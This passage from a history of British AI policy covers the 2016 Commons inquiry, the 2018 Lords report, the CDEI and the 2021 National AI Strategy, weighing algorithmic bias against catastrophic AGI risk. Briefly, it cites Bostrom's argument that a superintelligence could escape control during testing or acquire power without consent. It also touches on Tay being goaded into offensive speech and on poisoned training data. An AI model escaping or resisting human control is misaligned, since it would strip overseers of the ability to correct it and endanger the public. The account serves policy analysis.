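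The CDEI decided against proposing a new regulator or a new Act of Parliament. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for a regulator of algorithms, but the CDEI thought that acceptable practice differed too much between sectors such as banking and policing. It wanted existing regulators to work together and the government to reconsider legislation if that failed. This fitted the cases of August 2020 fairly well, since Bridges had won under existing law. But winning took him nearly three years and the support of a pressure group, and most people never learn that an algorithm has affected them.

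On the day the review was published, one of its three independent advisers welcomed many of its conclusions but said that it "does not go far enough", in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020). The adviser blamed the review's terms of reference, which centred on "bias", a word that people mainly associate with individual prejudice. A program can keep admitting fewer people from group B even when no prejudiced staff remain.

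## What did MPs make of both concerns in 2016?

In 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first parliamentary inquiry in which both algorithmic bias and machines beyond human control came up. The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. When the government could not produce one, the committee decided to look into the subject itself.

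According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the inquiry began on 22 March 2016, a week after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol. Donnelly (2016), who wrote to the committee for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, thought AlphaGo's success had helped draw attention to AI. The committee asked for evidence on jobs, on whether the UK was making the most of the technology, on research funding, and on social, legal and ethical issues. The last subject could include discrimination and catastrophe, but the committee named neither. It received 67 written submissions, including one from 61 primary school children, and questioned 12 witnesses at two hearings.

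### The hearing of 24 May

Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing with Elon Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" (*Oral evidence*, 2016). She contrasted this with the view that general AI was still decades off, and asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who had recently been a government chief scientific adviser, what was realistic. He said that narrow AI was already routine on smartphones and Facebook, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

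The Labour MP Graham Stringer half apologised before asking what he called the "Terminator" question, whether AI and robotics might get out of control as the weapons system does in the film. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, would not rule it out in the very long term, but said that science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings said the problem would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. When Stringer pressed the point, Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, replied that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, such scenarios would be "headed off right away". Nelson was assuming that regulators could control a machine more capable than themselves, which was in dispute and which nobody had shown.

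Stringer's apology is a small example of the embarrassment Anders Sandberg had described. Over the afternoon MPs also brought up *Star Trek*, *Demolition Man* and *Captain America*, and Blackwood ended the first panel by pulling everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss". Among the jokes, they also asked serious questions. Jim Dowd asked how anyone could make sure that a system that keeps learning will learn what its makers intended. Jennings said engineers could now prove that fixed software will or won't do certain things, if they were willing to pay for the tools, but nobody knew how to do this in general for software that adapts.

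Jennings also told the committee that regulation should cover applications of the technology and not its "foundational principles", because a driverless car and a phone that recognises speech may share the same underlying methods but carry very different dangers. This is the main idea behind *regulation at the point of use*, which means governing what people use AI for, through existing regulators, and leaving its development unregulated. The approach suits algorithmic bias, because a biased program does far more harm sorting job applications than sorting holiday photographs. It is a poor fit for Bostrom's argument, in which a superintelligence could escape control during testing, before anyone had put it to use.

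Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, who spoke on the second panel, said it was extremely hard to be confident about when AI would match people in almost all domains. He added that several surveys of AI researchers had produced surprisingly similar average answers. The average expert gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, though they also know it better than outsiders do.

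An MP aged 40 at the time would be between 64 and 74 at the dates the surveys gave for even odds. The average expert therefore disagreed with Jennings about what might happen in the lifetimes of those present. Jennings's panel had finished by then, and nobody asked him about the difference. In the decade since, AI has advanced faster than most experts expected, and the surveys' dates now look too late.

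Blackwood then asked what legislators should do. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for definitive answers to many of the long-term questions, and that MPs should not try to create them. He advised them to check whether the rules they wrote for current technology would still work if AI became radically more capable. For example, a rule that relies on an inspector to spot a system's mistakes works only as long as the inspector understands the task better than the system does. The Future of Humanity Institute summarised his evidence as a warning against policies implicitly based on an upper limit to what AI will be able to do.

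He also asked the government to support research. For most technologies, he said, it would be too early to study safety so far from completion, because the work gets easier as the technology takes shape. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme. He said reasonable people disagreed about whether it would be easy or hard to make powerful machines act in line with human interests, but he did not think the government should assume it would be easy.

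Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, shared the panel with him and said he had no idea how general AI would develop. He was worried about weapons that pick their own targets. He said a commander who sends a missile at one particular vehicle is clearly in control. The commander has less control over a weapon that strikes any vehicle of a certain type within a small area, and if the weapon roams over a wide area for a long time, the commander can hardly predict whom it will hit. Moyes wanted governments to agree on where "meaningful human control" ends. The British government held that existing humanitarian law was enough.

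### The second hearing

At the committee's other hearing, on 28 June, Rose Luckin, who studied AI in education at University College London, said general intelligence was a long way off, and Michael Osborne, an Oxford specialist in machine learning, called it "a very distant prospect" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Osborne argued that recent successes, such as machine translation, had come less from fundamental advances than from applying existing methods to narrow tasks for which there was now plenty of data. He was right about how those successes had come about, but he offered no evidence on whether the same approach would stop working before it reached general intelligence.

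Osborne was more worried about systems already in use. Tania Mathias, a Conservative MP, asked how anyone could verify that a learning system still worked as its makers intended, and called this "the Hollywood question". Osborne disagreed with the label and said the question was critical for his field. He said researchers had concentrated on getting slightly better scores on well-defined tasks and had treated understanding the results as a secondary goal. He described himself as a critic of deep learning because he thought it harder to verify than other methods.

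Dave Coplin of Microsoft raised bias without being asked about it. He said that every algorithm contains the biases of the people who wrote it. His example was an algorithm for making tea, which would start with a warm pot if a British person wrote it and with a cup of lukewarm water if a North American did. This explains how a programmer's habits get into a set of instructions, but not how a program trained on past decisions can pick up discrimination that its programmer doesn't know about.

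Microsoft's chatbot Tay had recently provided a better illustration. It learned from the people who talked to it, and within 16 hours they had taught it to say such hurtful things that the company withdrew it. Coplin said that the researchers had been naive, and that a similar chatbot in China had held more than 40 million conversations without being goaded into the same behaviour. Tay worked roughly as designed, yet it produced offensive speech and behaved in a way that nobody at the company wanted. Because a learning system could fail in both ways, people on both sides of the argument about superintelligence were interested in verifying such systems.

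### What the institutes, their critics and DeepMind wrote

The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER submitted joint written evidence with the Global Priorities Project in Oxford and the Future of Life Institute. They proposed a commission on AI modelled on Baroness Warnock's, which had examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Jennings praised the same model at the hearing because it had led to an authority to regulate fertility treatment, whereas nobody had consulted the public early enough about genetically modified crops. According to the Oxford Martin School (2016), the Future of Humanity Institute also recommended regulatory bodies in both industry and government, and a standing group in which AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, companies and ministries could work together.

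The institutes' requests were moderate. MPs could agree to a commission without believing in superintelligence, and the commission could take up the subject later if the evidence became stronger. But this also meant that MPs could accept the proposal without discussing the worry behind it.

AAAI, an international society of AI researchers, and UKCRC, an expert panel on British computing research, put the sceptics' case in a joint response. They thought any danger from superintelligent AI was many decades away, if it existed at all, because computers had become exponentially more powerful over 50 years but machine intelligence had not kept pace. They saw a more immediate danger in AI that was "too dumb rather than too smart". People would see AlphaGo win and greatly overestimate how much the systems they met at work or in hospital understood.

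The sceptics' argument about hardware was a fair reading of the previous half-century. It was weaker as a forecast in 2016, because AlexNet had by then given researchers reason to think that faster processors and more data would directly improve neural networks. The sceptics still took the problem of control seriously. They described work on methods for verifying AI as "very much in its infancy", wanted people to oversee AI in all its uses, and suggested that Britain call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Their views on what researchers should do next were close to Cotton-Barratt's.

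Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, wrote in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance* that many public fears about robots and AI were misplaced and perhaps fuelled by hype, but that some came from genuine worries about matters such as jobs or privacy.

In the passages the committee quoted from DeepMind's submission, the company wrote mainly about the economy. It expected AI to create new kinds of work and make some existing skills less relevant, and it considered digital skills among the most important things for the country to provide. It also raised AI's possible role in autonomous weapons and the consequences for global stability, and said that AlphaGo could not "for the moment" do anything besides play Go. The committee also cited the submission when it listed DeepMind's ethics board among attempts to create ethical frameworks.

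### The visit to DeepMind

Blackwood and two Conservative colleagues, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman, visited DeepMind's offices at King's Cross on 6 June. They met two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and then Demis Hassabis. According to the committee's note of the visit, the MPs watched a video of the Atari agent, heard how AlphaGo was trained, and learned about the company's work on kidney injury, including that its app did not use AI. New Scientist had published the terms of the Royal Free agreement five weeks earlier.

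The other two topics were ethics and safety. DeepMind said both must be paramount and that it was talking to other companies about standards. On safety, the note mentions "safe exploration", the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous. For instance, a cleaning robot may experiment with mops, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

The MPs recorded no discussion of extinction or of AGI, although building AGI was DeepMind's purpose. They also did not record meeting Shane Legg, the founder who had spoken most openly about extinction. Their note of the visit is less than a page and a half long and may leave things out, but if DeepMind had warned them of a catastrophe, they would probably have recorded it.

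### How the committee divided its report

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Its 99 numbered paragraphs give a rough measure of what the MPs thought important.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, including general AI | 1–11 | 11 |
| Jobs, education and skills | 12–37 | 26 |
| Introduction to ethical and legal issues | 38 | 1 |
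| Verification | 39–42 | 4 |
| Transparency of decisions | 43–46 | 4 |
| Bias | 47–49 | 3 |
| Privacy and consent | 50–51 | 2 |
| Accountability and liability, including weapons | 52–58 | 7 |
| Governance and public dialogue | 59–74 | 16 |
| Research, funding and innovation | 75–99 | 25 |

Just over half the report, 51 paragraphs, was about the economy and research funding. Three paragraphs were about bias, so the report offers little evidence that British politicians began the decade preoccupied with it.

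MPs received a lot of conflicting evidence on jobs. Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Benedikt Frey estimated that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Their estimate was based on what machines would be able to do, and did not account for cost or for resistance from workers and voters. The accountancy firm Deloitte, which had worked with them, calculated that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as jobs paying £100,000 or more. Its witness also told MPs that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs over the previous 15 years but had helped to create 3.5 million. The committee did not choose between the forecasts. It concluded that people would have to keep retraining, and criticised the government for not having published its promised digital strategy.

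In the paragraphs on bias, the committee wrote that cases of discrimination "accidentally built into AI systems" had recently come to light. Its main example was from the US, where Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas in 2015. Two researchers at Nottingham, Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada, explained in evidence that any system that learns from data can absorb the cultural biases in that data. The committee also questioned how much attention developers were paying to the problem. It did not mention St George's, where a British public body had found discrimination by computer 28 years earlier. For safeguards it looked to the GDPR, which was due to apply in 2018, rather than the Equality Act, which was already in force.

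The committee gave general AI less space than bias. In paragraph 6 it said that people still debated when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It then quoted a warning by Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever", but moved on to robots without commenting on it. In its discussion of verification, the committee cited work by DeepMind and Oxford on interrupting AI safely and, following the press, called the method a "kill switch". The term was too strong, because the method covered only temporary interruptions.

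The committee quoted people who worried about catastrophe, but mostly on other subjects. It quoted Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo's reasoning, transparency and medical privacy, and the Global Priorities Project on employment during the industrial revolution. It named the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as proof of Britain's "intellectual leadership" without explaining that they studied threats to human survival. Its report left out the survey dates and Cotton-Barratt's advice to write rules that would still work for much more powerful systems.

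None of the report's eight conclusions and recommendations mentions catastrophic risk. This was understandable given the evidence the MPs had heard. Most of the witnesses who gave a view thought general AI was far away, and the one who worked for an institute concerned with extinction had told them not to try to settle the question. Leaving out the dates is harder to defend. If there was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI in the 2020s, and a 5 per cent chance (Legg's lower figure) that it would then cause extinction, the combined chance would be 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200, by the end of 2029. Both numbers were guesses, as Legg said of his own, but governments prepare for much less likely emergencies.

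### The proposed Commission on AI

The committee thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" for AI, but it thought careful scrutiny had to begin at once. It wanted the Alan Turing Institute to host a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would study the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments". The commission would set out principles for developing and applying AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers, people from industry and campaign groups, and members of the public.

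The phrase about limits, which the committee did not explain, is the closest it came to a recommendation on catastrophic risk. Read literally, the phrase covers rules on how capable AI may become, which would go well beyond Jennings's advice to regulate only uses. But nobody at either hearing had asked for a cap on capability, and the phrase could equally have meant that some applications, such as autonomous weapons, should be banned. The wording would have allowed a commission to study superintelligence without requiring it to.

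The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that the committee had cited Cotton-Barratt's evidence in support of the proposal. His institute had some influence, but so did others. Geoff Mulgan, head of the innovation charity Nesta, had called for a Machine Intelligence Commission that February, and the committee cited him too. Mulgan wanted a body that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. He argued that people would not accept the technology without informed trust. That argument applied to medical records and recruitment software as much as to superintelligence, and the MPs wrote far more about public trust than about human survival.

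The MPs were also impatient for more AI. Ministers had promised in March 2015 to set up a leadership council for robotics, then dropped the idea. The committee wanted it revived, along with a national strategy and an institute. In a press release, WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, Mathias, then acting chair, complained that government leadership had been lacking. Google, Amazon and other companies had just formed a group to consider the risks and benefits of AI, but she said the government still had its own responsibilities.

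### The government's reply

Alan Wilson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, wrote to the committee on 21 October that the institute would welcome the chance to lead the creation of the commission if the recommendation went ahead. Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's new chair, welcomed the offer, and Tech Monitor called this a big step towards an AI ethics board. But it was up to ministers to decide whether the recommendation went ahead.

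Ministers were more interested in the economic half of the report. In a letter of 30 November, the prime minister, Theresa May, thanked a different group of advisers for their own report on robotics and AI (10 Downing Street, 2016). From the MPs' inquiry, she picked out the case for a government strategy and the emphasis on science and engineering skills. The government already had another plan for governance. In a written answer of 19 December, a minister pointed to a review of data governance by the Royal Society and the British Academy and said that its first recommendations should come in 2017 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

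The government formally responded on 16 January 2017, about five weeks after the usual deadline. The next day Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who chaired the academies' review, welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation for AI (Royal Society, 2017). They had reason to be pleased, since the government was relying on their project. But the signal committed ministers to very little, and the standing commission at the Turing Institute was never set up.

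The choice to review data governance affected which concerns were considered. Leyser and Richardson described their subject as technology already present in phones, smart meters and toys. Privacy and bias fit naturally into a study of how organisations use data, but controlling a machine that does not yet exist fits much less well. When the government announced the CDEI, the advisory body that later reviewed algorithmic bias, the British Academy's *The importance of governance in today’s data driven world* described it as partly a direct response to a recommendation from the data governance review.

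## Why did the Lords and the government set superintelligence aside in 2018?

While ministers waited for the academies' review of data governance, the Royal Society finished a separate study of machine learning. It was the first of several British reports in 2017 and 2018 that treated AI as a set of tools for particular tasks.

### The Royal Society on machine learning

The working group behind the Royal Society's *Machine learning*, published on 25 April 2017, included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Margaret Boden, who thought AGI might never arrive; and Nick Jennings, who had told MPs that general AI was extremely far off. The group studied what machine learning might do over the next five to ten years. That time frame largely excluded human-level AI, because experts in the surveys MPs had heard about thought it unlikely so soon.

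The group described a kind of bias that can arise without any past prejudice. Suppose a lender's program correctly finds that older people default on mortgages more often than younger people who are otherwise similar. Society may still decide that refusing loans on that basis is age discrimination. One strict remedy would be to allow only programs whose results show no correlation with a characteristic such as ethnicity. The college that judged applicants by postcode would pass this test only if it admitted equal shares of groups A and B. The group said researchers still had to work out how to build programs with this property.

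Another of its examples shows how an accurate program can be dangerous. A model designed for hospitals predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die or suffer complications, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than doctors expected. Those patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that relied on the model would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that kept them alive.

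The group wrote only briefly about security and control, and mostly about cyber-attacks on connected devices. It asked for research into the unintended consequences of machine learning systems, but did not raise the possibility that a machine might resist control. IBTimes UK's *Will robots take over our jobs?* presented the report as an antidote to fearmongering, and listed among its key points that humans will always be in control. The group's request for research on control suggests that it was not sure of this.

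The Royal Society wanted a new framework for governing data but opposed one for machine learning as a whole. Its group argued that machine learning algorithms are just computer programs, and that governing all computer programming would be odd. Most uses, such as planning a journey or running a warehouse, are uncontroversial. The difficult questions also vary by sector, so medical regulators should deal with medical programs and financial regulators with lending programs.

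This is a good argument against a single law for every use of AI. It is much weaker against a law that covers only a few very powerful systems, because such a law would not affect warehouses or journey planners. The group did not discuss a law of that kind.

### A review and a strategy for growth

The government's own review, published on 15 October 2017, was about industry. In it, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentAI, made 18 recommendations for making Britain the best place in the world for AI businesses, covering skills, the adoption of AI, data and research.

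Hall and Pesenti treated risk largely as a matter of trust. They proposed *data trusts*, standard agreements that let organisations share data safely and fairly. They also proposed an AI Council to bring together industry, academia and government, partly because people would need confidence in complex AI systems. They wanted the Alan Turing Institute to become the national centre for AI research.

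Ministers took up these ideas in the Industrial Strategy white paper of 27 November 2017, which made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" for the economy. They announced the AI Council, a Government Office for AI to support it, and the CDEI, which would advise on "ethical, safe and innovative uses of data, including AI". They therefore treated safety as a quality of how organisations use data.

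### The Lords' inquiry

On 29 June 2017, the House of Lords appointed a select committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones chaired it, and the other members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford. Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, was a member of the Lords but was not on the committee.

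The Lords inquiry was much larger than the Commons inquiry. The peers received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses at 22 sessions. They visited DeepMind, met academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre, and took a lesson in programming a neural network.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018) on 16 April. In the summary, the committee said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". There seems to have been little disagreement about the report as a whole. When the Lords debated it on 19 November, Clement-Jones thanked the members for achieving "such a high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018).

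### Why superintelligence seemed remote

The committee set superintelligence aside partly by defining "artificial intelligence" in its report as narrow systems, which perform specific tasks, unless it stated otherwise. It said that narrow systems had improved quickly and were likely to affect people's lives most, whereas there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. Its source for the claim about AGI was one piece of written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford.

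Wooldridge was well qualified to judge progress towards AGI, but the judgement depends on what counts as progress. No program in 2018 could do more than a small fraction of what a person can, though the general learning method behind DeepMind's Atari agent was arguably a step towards AGI.

The peers also knew that AI had disappointed people before. In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, reporting to the Science Research Council, doubted that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if at all. Ten years later the government launched the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing research effort that failed to make British technology firms more competitive. Researchers call the slumps in confidence and funding that followed such failures *AI winters*. The committee thought investment would probably persist this time, because companies were already using AI in products, but that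 the excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely.

That was sensible advice for an investor but weaker evidence about AGI, because two earlier slumps are a poor guide to methods that had only recently had enough data and computing power to work well. The committee itself named data and computing power as causes of the recent advances.

Some witnesses went further and argued that talk of superintelligence did harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, and the technology writer John Naughton thought it drew attention away from immediate threats to remote ones. Others feared a public reaction like the one against genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the peers that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks.

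Many of those who wanted more cheerful coverage worked on AI and stood to lose from public hostility. But the committee concluded that the government should not try to promote an entirely positive picture of AI, and reported a complaint from two academics that scientists seeking grants exaggerated what AI could do. Although exaggerating what a system can do today is different from warning about what a later one might do, a campaign against hype can easily discredit both.

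People who worried about the longer term also gave evidence. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute made a submission, which the peers cited when discussing fraudulent emails. They cited the Leverhulme Centre on biased data and on whether to publish dangerous research. As in the Commons inquiry, politicians valued these institutes mostly for what they knew about more immediate problems.

### Prejudice, explanations and data monopolies

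The committee gave 15 paragraphs to prejudice and three to the distinction between narrow and general AI. The witness Olivier Thereaux, from the Open Data Institute, which campaigns for open access to data, repeated a description of machine learning as "like money laundering for bias", meaning that prejudice fed into it comes out looking like a neutral calculation.

Most of the committee's examples were American. It heard that COMPAS, a program that helps US judges with sentencing and parole, overestimated the risk that black defendants would reoffend and underestimated the risk for white defendants. Google's photo app had labelled black people as gorillas in 2015. Almost three years later, Google still hadn't fixed the fault and had instead stopped people from searching their photos for gorillas. In Britain, Durham police were looking into software similar to COMPAS to help decide whether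 to keep suspects in custody.

The peers recommended a public competition, open to applicants by spring 2019, to develop tools for auditing the data that AI systems learn from. They wanted these tools to test whether the data represented the population and whether a system was likely to make prejudiced decisions. The second test is essential because accurate data can still record past discrimination, as at St George's.

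The committee's most demanding proposal was that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks, whose developers often cannot explain how they work. The committee was thinking of loans and medical treatment, but the rule would also have helped people who feared losing control of AI, because it would have pushed companies to understand their systems before relying on them.

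The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also worried about the power of large technology companies. A search engine with more users collects more data, which improves its results and attracts still more users, so smaller rivals find it hard to catch up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that this does not create monopolies because customers can give the same information to another company. That is true of a date of birth, but much less true of the records of billions of past searches. The committee asked the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review how the big companies were using data and whether they were monopolising it.

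### Misuse, and a warning from Oxford and Cambridge

In February 2018, two months before the Lords' report, 26 experts published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER produced it with the American organisations OpenAI, the Center for a New American Security and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The experts looked about five years ahead at threats to digital, physical and political security, such as automated hacking, drone attacks and convincing fake videos.

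One threat was *spear phishing*, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent email to suit a particular victim. Researching each person takes time, which limits the damage. AI could do much of this work, and so increase the damage even if the fraud were no more ingenious. Suppose a fraudster can write 20 such emails a day and one in 20 succeeds, giving one victim a day. If AI lets the fraudster send 20,000 a day, and only one in 200 succeeds because the emails are less convincing, there are 100 victims a day.

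The peers took this example from the experts' report. *AI in the UK* opens with an imaginary day in which the reader gets an email, apparently from their partner, asking for their bank details. A footnote cites the experts' report on mass spear phishing. In the chapter on misuse, the committee used the Future of Humanity Institute's written evidence to make the same point. It also discussed how criminals might corrupt the data an AI system learns from, and how small changes to a picture can make a program mistake one object for another. The committee was surprised that the Cabinet Office's interim cyber security strategy mentioned the opportunities of AI but not its risks.

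Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre suggested that scientists should withhold from publication about 1 per cent of research on applications with a high risk of misuse. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute preferred guidelines to firm rules. He compared AI to 3D printing, which lets people make guns but has also led to medical advances. The committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants explained how it could be misused and how they would prevent misuse. This was close to the February report's advice that researchers take the possible misuse of their work seriously.

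The committee was bolder about weapons. The Ministry of Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no such weapons and would not develop any. The committee compared this with the definitions of eight other governments, most of which required only that a weapon could choose and attack targets without human involvement. Under the British definition, a drone that picked its own targets by following a program might not count as autonomous. The committee asked the government to adopt a definition closer to those of other governments within eight months.

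### Principles instead of a law

Witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed its own law. Some thought existing law on data and faulty products was enough, some wanted to proceed in stages, and others wanted immediate action. The committee noted that few witnesses said clearly what specific regulation it should consider. One practical objection to a general law came from the academic Jerry Fishenden, who warned that if Parliament regulated only "AI" software, some companies might stop using the label.

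The committee concluded that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own sectors, with enough money and powers to do so. It asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to study who is liable when an AI system causes harm. It also proposed five principles, which Inside Privacy's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update*, a law firm's summary, describes as the basis of a code for all sectors. In outline they were:

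- Developers should create AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
- AI should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use AI to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
- Everyone has the right to an education that will let them flourish alongside AI.
- No one should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

The principle about hurting and deceiving people could apply to both weapons and superintelligence. But it assumes that a person decides whether to give a machine that power, whereas Bostrom had argued that a machine might acquire it without anyone's consent.

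The committee also had a national reason to focus on ethics. It cited an estimate that the US had invested about $18.2 billion in AI between early 2012 and mid-2016, compared with $2.6 billion in China and $850 million in Britain. Britain could not match that spending, but it might lead in setting standards. In UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, Clement-Jones spoke of a "unique opportunity" to lead other countries in developing AI ethically. The committee wanted the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common framework for ethical AI. No such summit took place by then, and the one Britain held in 2023 was about the safety of frontier AI.

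### Did the committee leave out serious warnings?

Hawking and his co-authors had already warned in 2014 against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Such warnings were fairly well known. SCL's *AI*, an article for a society of technology lawyers, begins with Musk and Hawking and calls their views part of the context for the Lords' report. The peers also listed the 2016 Commons report among those they had tried to build on, but it omitted the dates that expert surveys gave for human-level AI.

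Walsh, Naughton and others replied that politicians should deal first with harms people can already see. A government can count the people a biased program rejects, find out why, and change the rule. In 2018 it could not inspect a superintelligence or test a law against one, and a badly chosen law might only have slowed useful research. The peers also had limited time, and the threats they discussed were real.

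This is a good reason to spend most of a report on present harms, but it does not explain why the committee made no recommendation about AGI. It could have asked an official body to follow progress and report each year. The committee also looked beyond visible harms, spending 13 paragraphs on autonomous weapons although the Ministry of Defence expected that fully autonomous ones would not exist for many years, if ever. The peers evidently thought those weapons were nearer than the ministry did, so their real reason for leaving out superintelligence was that they judged it too distant.

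That judgement was reasonable given what they had heard, but it looked worse over time. In June 2018, two months after their report, OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models, from which it later developed ChatGPT.

### The government's response and its new bodies

Ministers replied to the committee's report on 28 June, about ten weeks after its publication, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). None of the committee's recommendations dealt with superintelligence, so ministers did not need to take a position on it.

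The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) begins with productivity, efficiency and innovation. It repeats the prime minister's aim, announced in May, of using AI to transform the prevention and treatment of chronic disease by 2030. Ministers were less keen on new duties for companies. When the committee asked for a voluntary industry scheme to tell people when AI was making significant decisions about them, ministers said they would raise this with the AI Council and that each business could decide for itself until then. They also warned that too much emphasis on transparency might deter development, and that transparency could be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. They treated that difficulty as a reason to relax the demand for explanations, although the peers had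 seen it as a reason to delay some uses of deep learning.

The Office for AI was a joint unit of the business department and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In the Industrial Strategy, ministers had asked it and the AI Council to champion research and innovation, speed up the adoption of AI, make people more aware of its advantages, and increase diversity among those who work on it. The Lords wanted the office to write a national policy framework as well, and to stop the new bodies from interfering with each other's work.

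The job of thinking about harm went to the CDEI. The Conservatives had promised a commission on the use and ethics of data in their 2017 manifesto, and the academies had recommended a body to oversee data governance. MPs had proposed in 2016 that the Alan Turing Institute do this work, but Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, told the peers he thought another body should consider the ethics because the institute was supposed to champion AI research and take sponsorship from companies.

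Hancock wanted the CDEI to develop an ethical framework, recommend policy changes, promote standards for the use of data, help create data trusts and publicly advocate for the technology's benefits. The last role fits poorly with the others, because a body that has to promote a technology may hesitate to criticise it. He compared the CDEI to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which can refuse a clinic a licence, but he said the CDEI would not be a regulator. In January 2018 the government advertised for someone to chair an interim version and said it would give the permanent one a basis in law "in due course", but it never did so.

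None of the duties that ministers described to the committee involved AGI. The CDEI could have raised the subject in its advice, but the Chancellor assigned it the review of algorithmic bias in that October's Budget.

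## When did catastrophic risk enter government policy?

In September 2021, the British government wrote for the first time that it took the long-term danger of AGI seriously. Ministers had asked the CDEI to review algorithmic bias three years earlier. The government had no organisation devoted to the danger from AGI until 2023.

Before then it had produced a speech and some written commitments. Money and staff are stronger evidence of what a government intends, because ministers could have used them for something else.

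### Johnson at the United Nations

Boris Johnson had been prime minister for two months when he addressed the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019. Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, asked whether AI would bring robots to look after old people or "pink eyed terminators" that would travel back in time to cull humanity. He did not mention extinction by AI again. He then asked whether synthetic biology would bring "terrifying limbless chickens" to people's tables, and soon afterwards he rejected "anti-scientific pessimism".

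Johnson spent much longer on surveillance and on who should own personal data. He imagined mattresses that monitor nightmares and a voice assistant that only pretends to take orders. He also asked whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage or which medicines a patient receives, and added, "How do you plead with an algorithm?" A similar worry lay behind the Lords' demand in 2018 that AI systems should explain their decisions.

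UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) nevertheless reported that Johnson had focused mainly on the "looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok". A reader relying on that summary would date the government's concern about catastrophe two years too early.

Johnson wanted countries to agree on global principles for new technology, and invited the delegates to a summit in London the following year. He announced no funding or new body, and the summit did not take place in 2020.

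### A sentence in the National AI Strategy

The government made its first written commitment on catastrophic risk on 22 September 2021, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National AI Strategy* (2021). Ministers presented the strategy as a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and most of it is about skills, computing power and investment. They put public spending on AI since 2014 at more than £2.3 billion, on projects such as an NHS laboratory, driverless vehicles and doctoral training.

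The passage on AGI is near the end, on pages 60 and 61, in the last part of the governance chapter. In it, the government first states that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring to Britain and other countries. A *non-aligned* system is one whose aims differ from those people intended. The next sentence of the passage is about problems "here and now", such as faked videos, misinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure.

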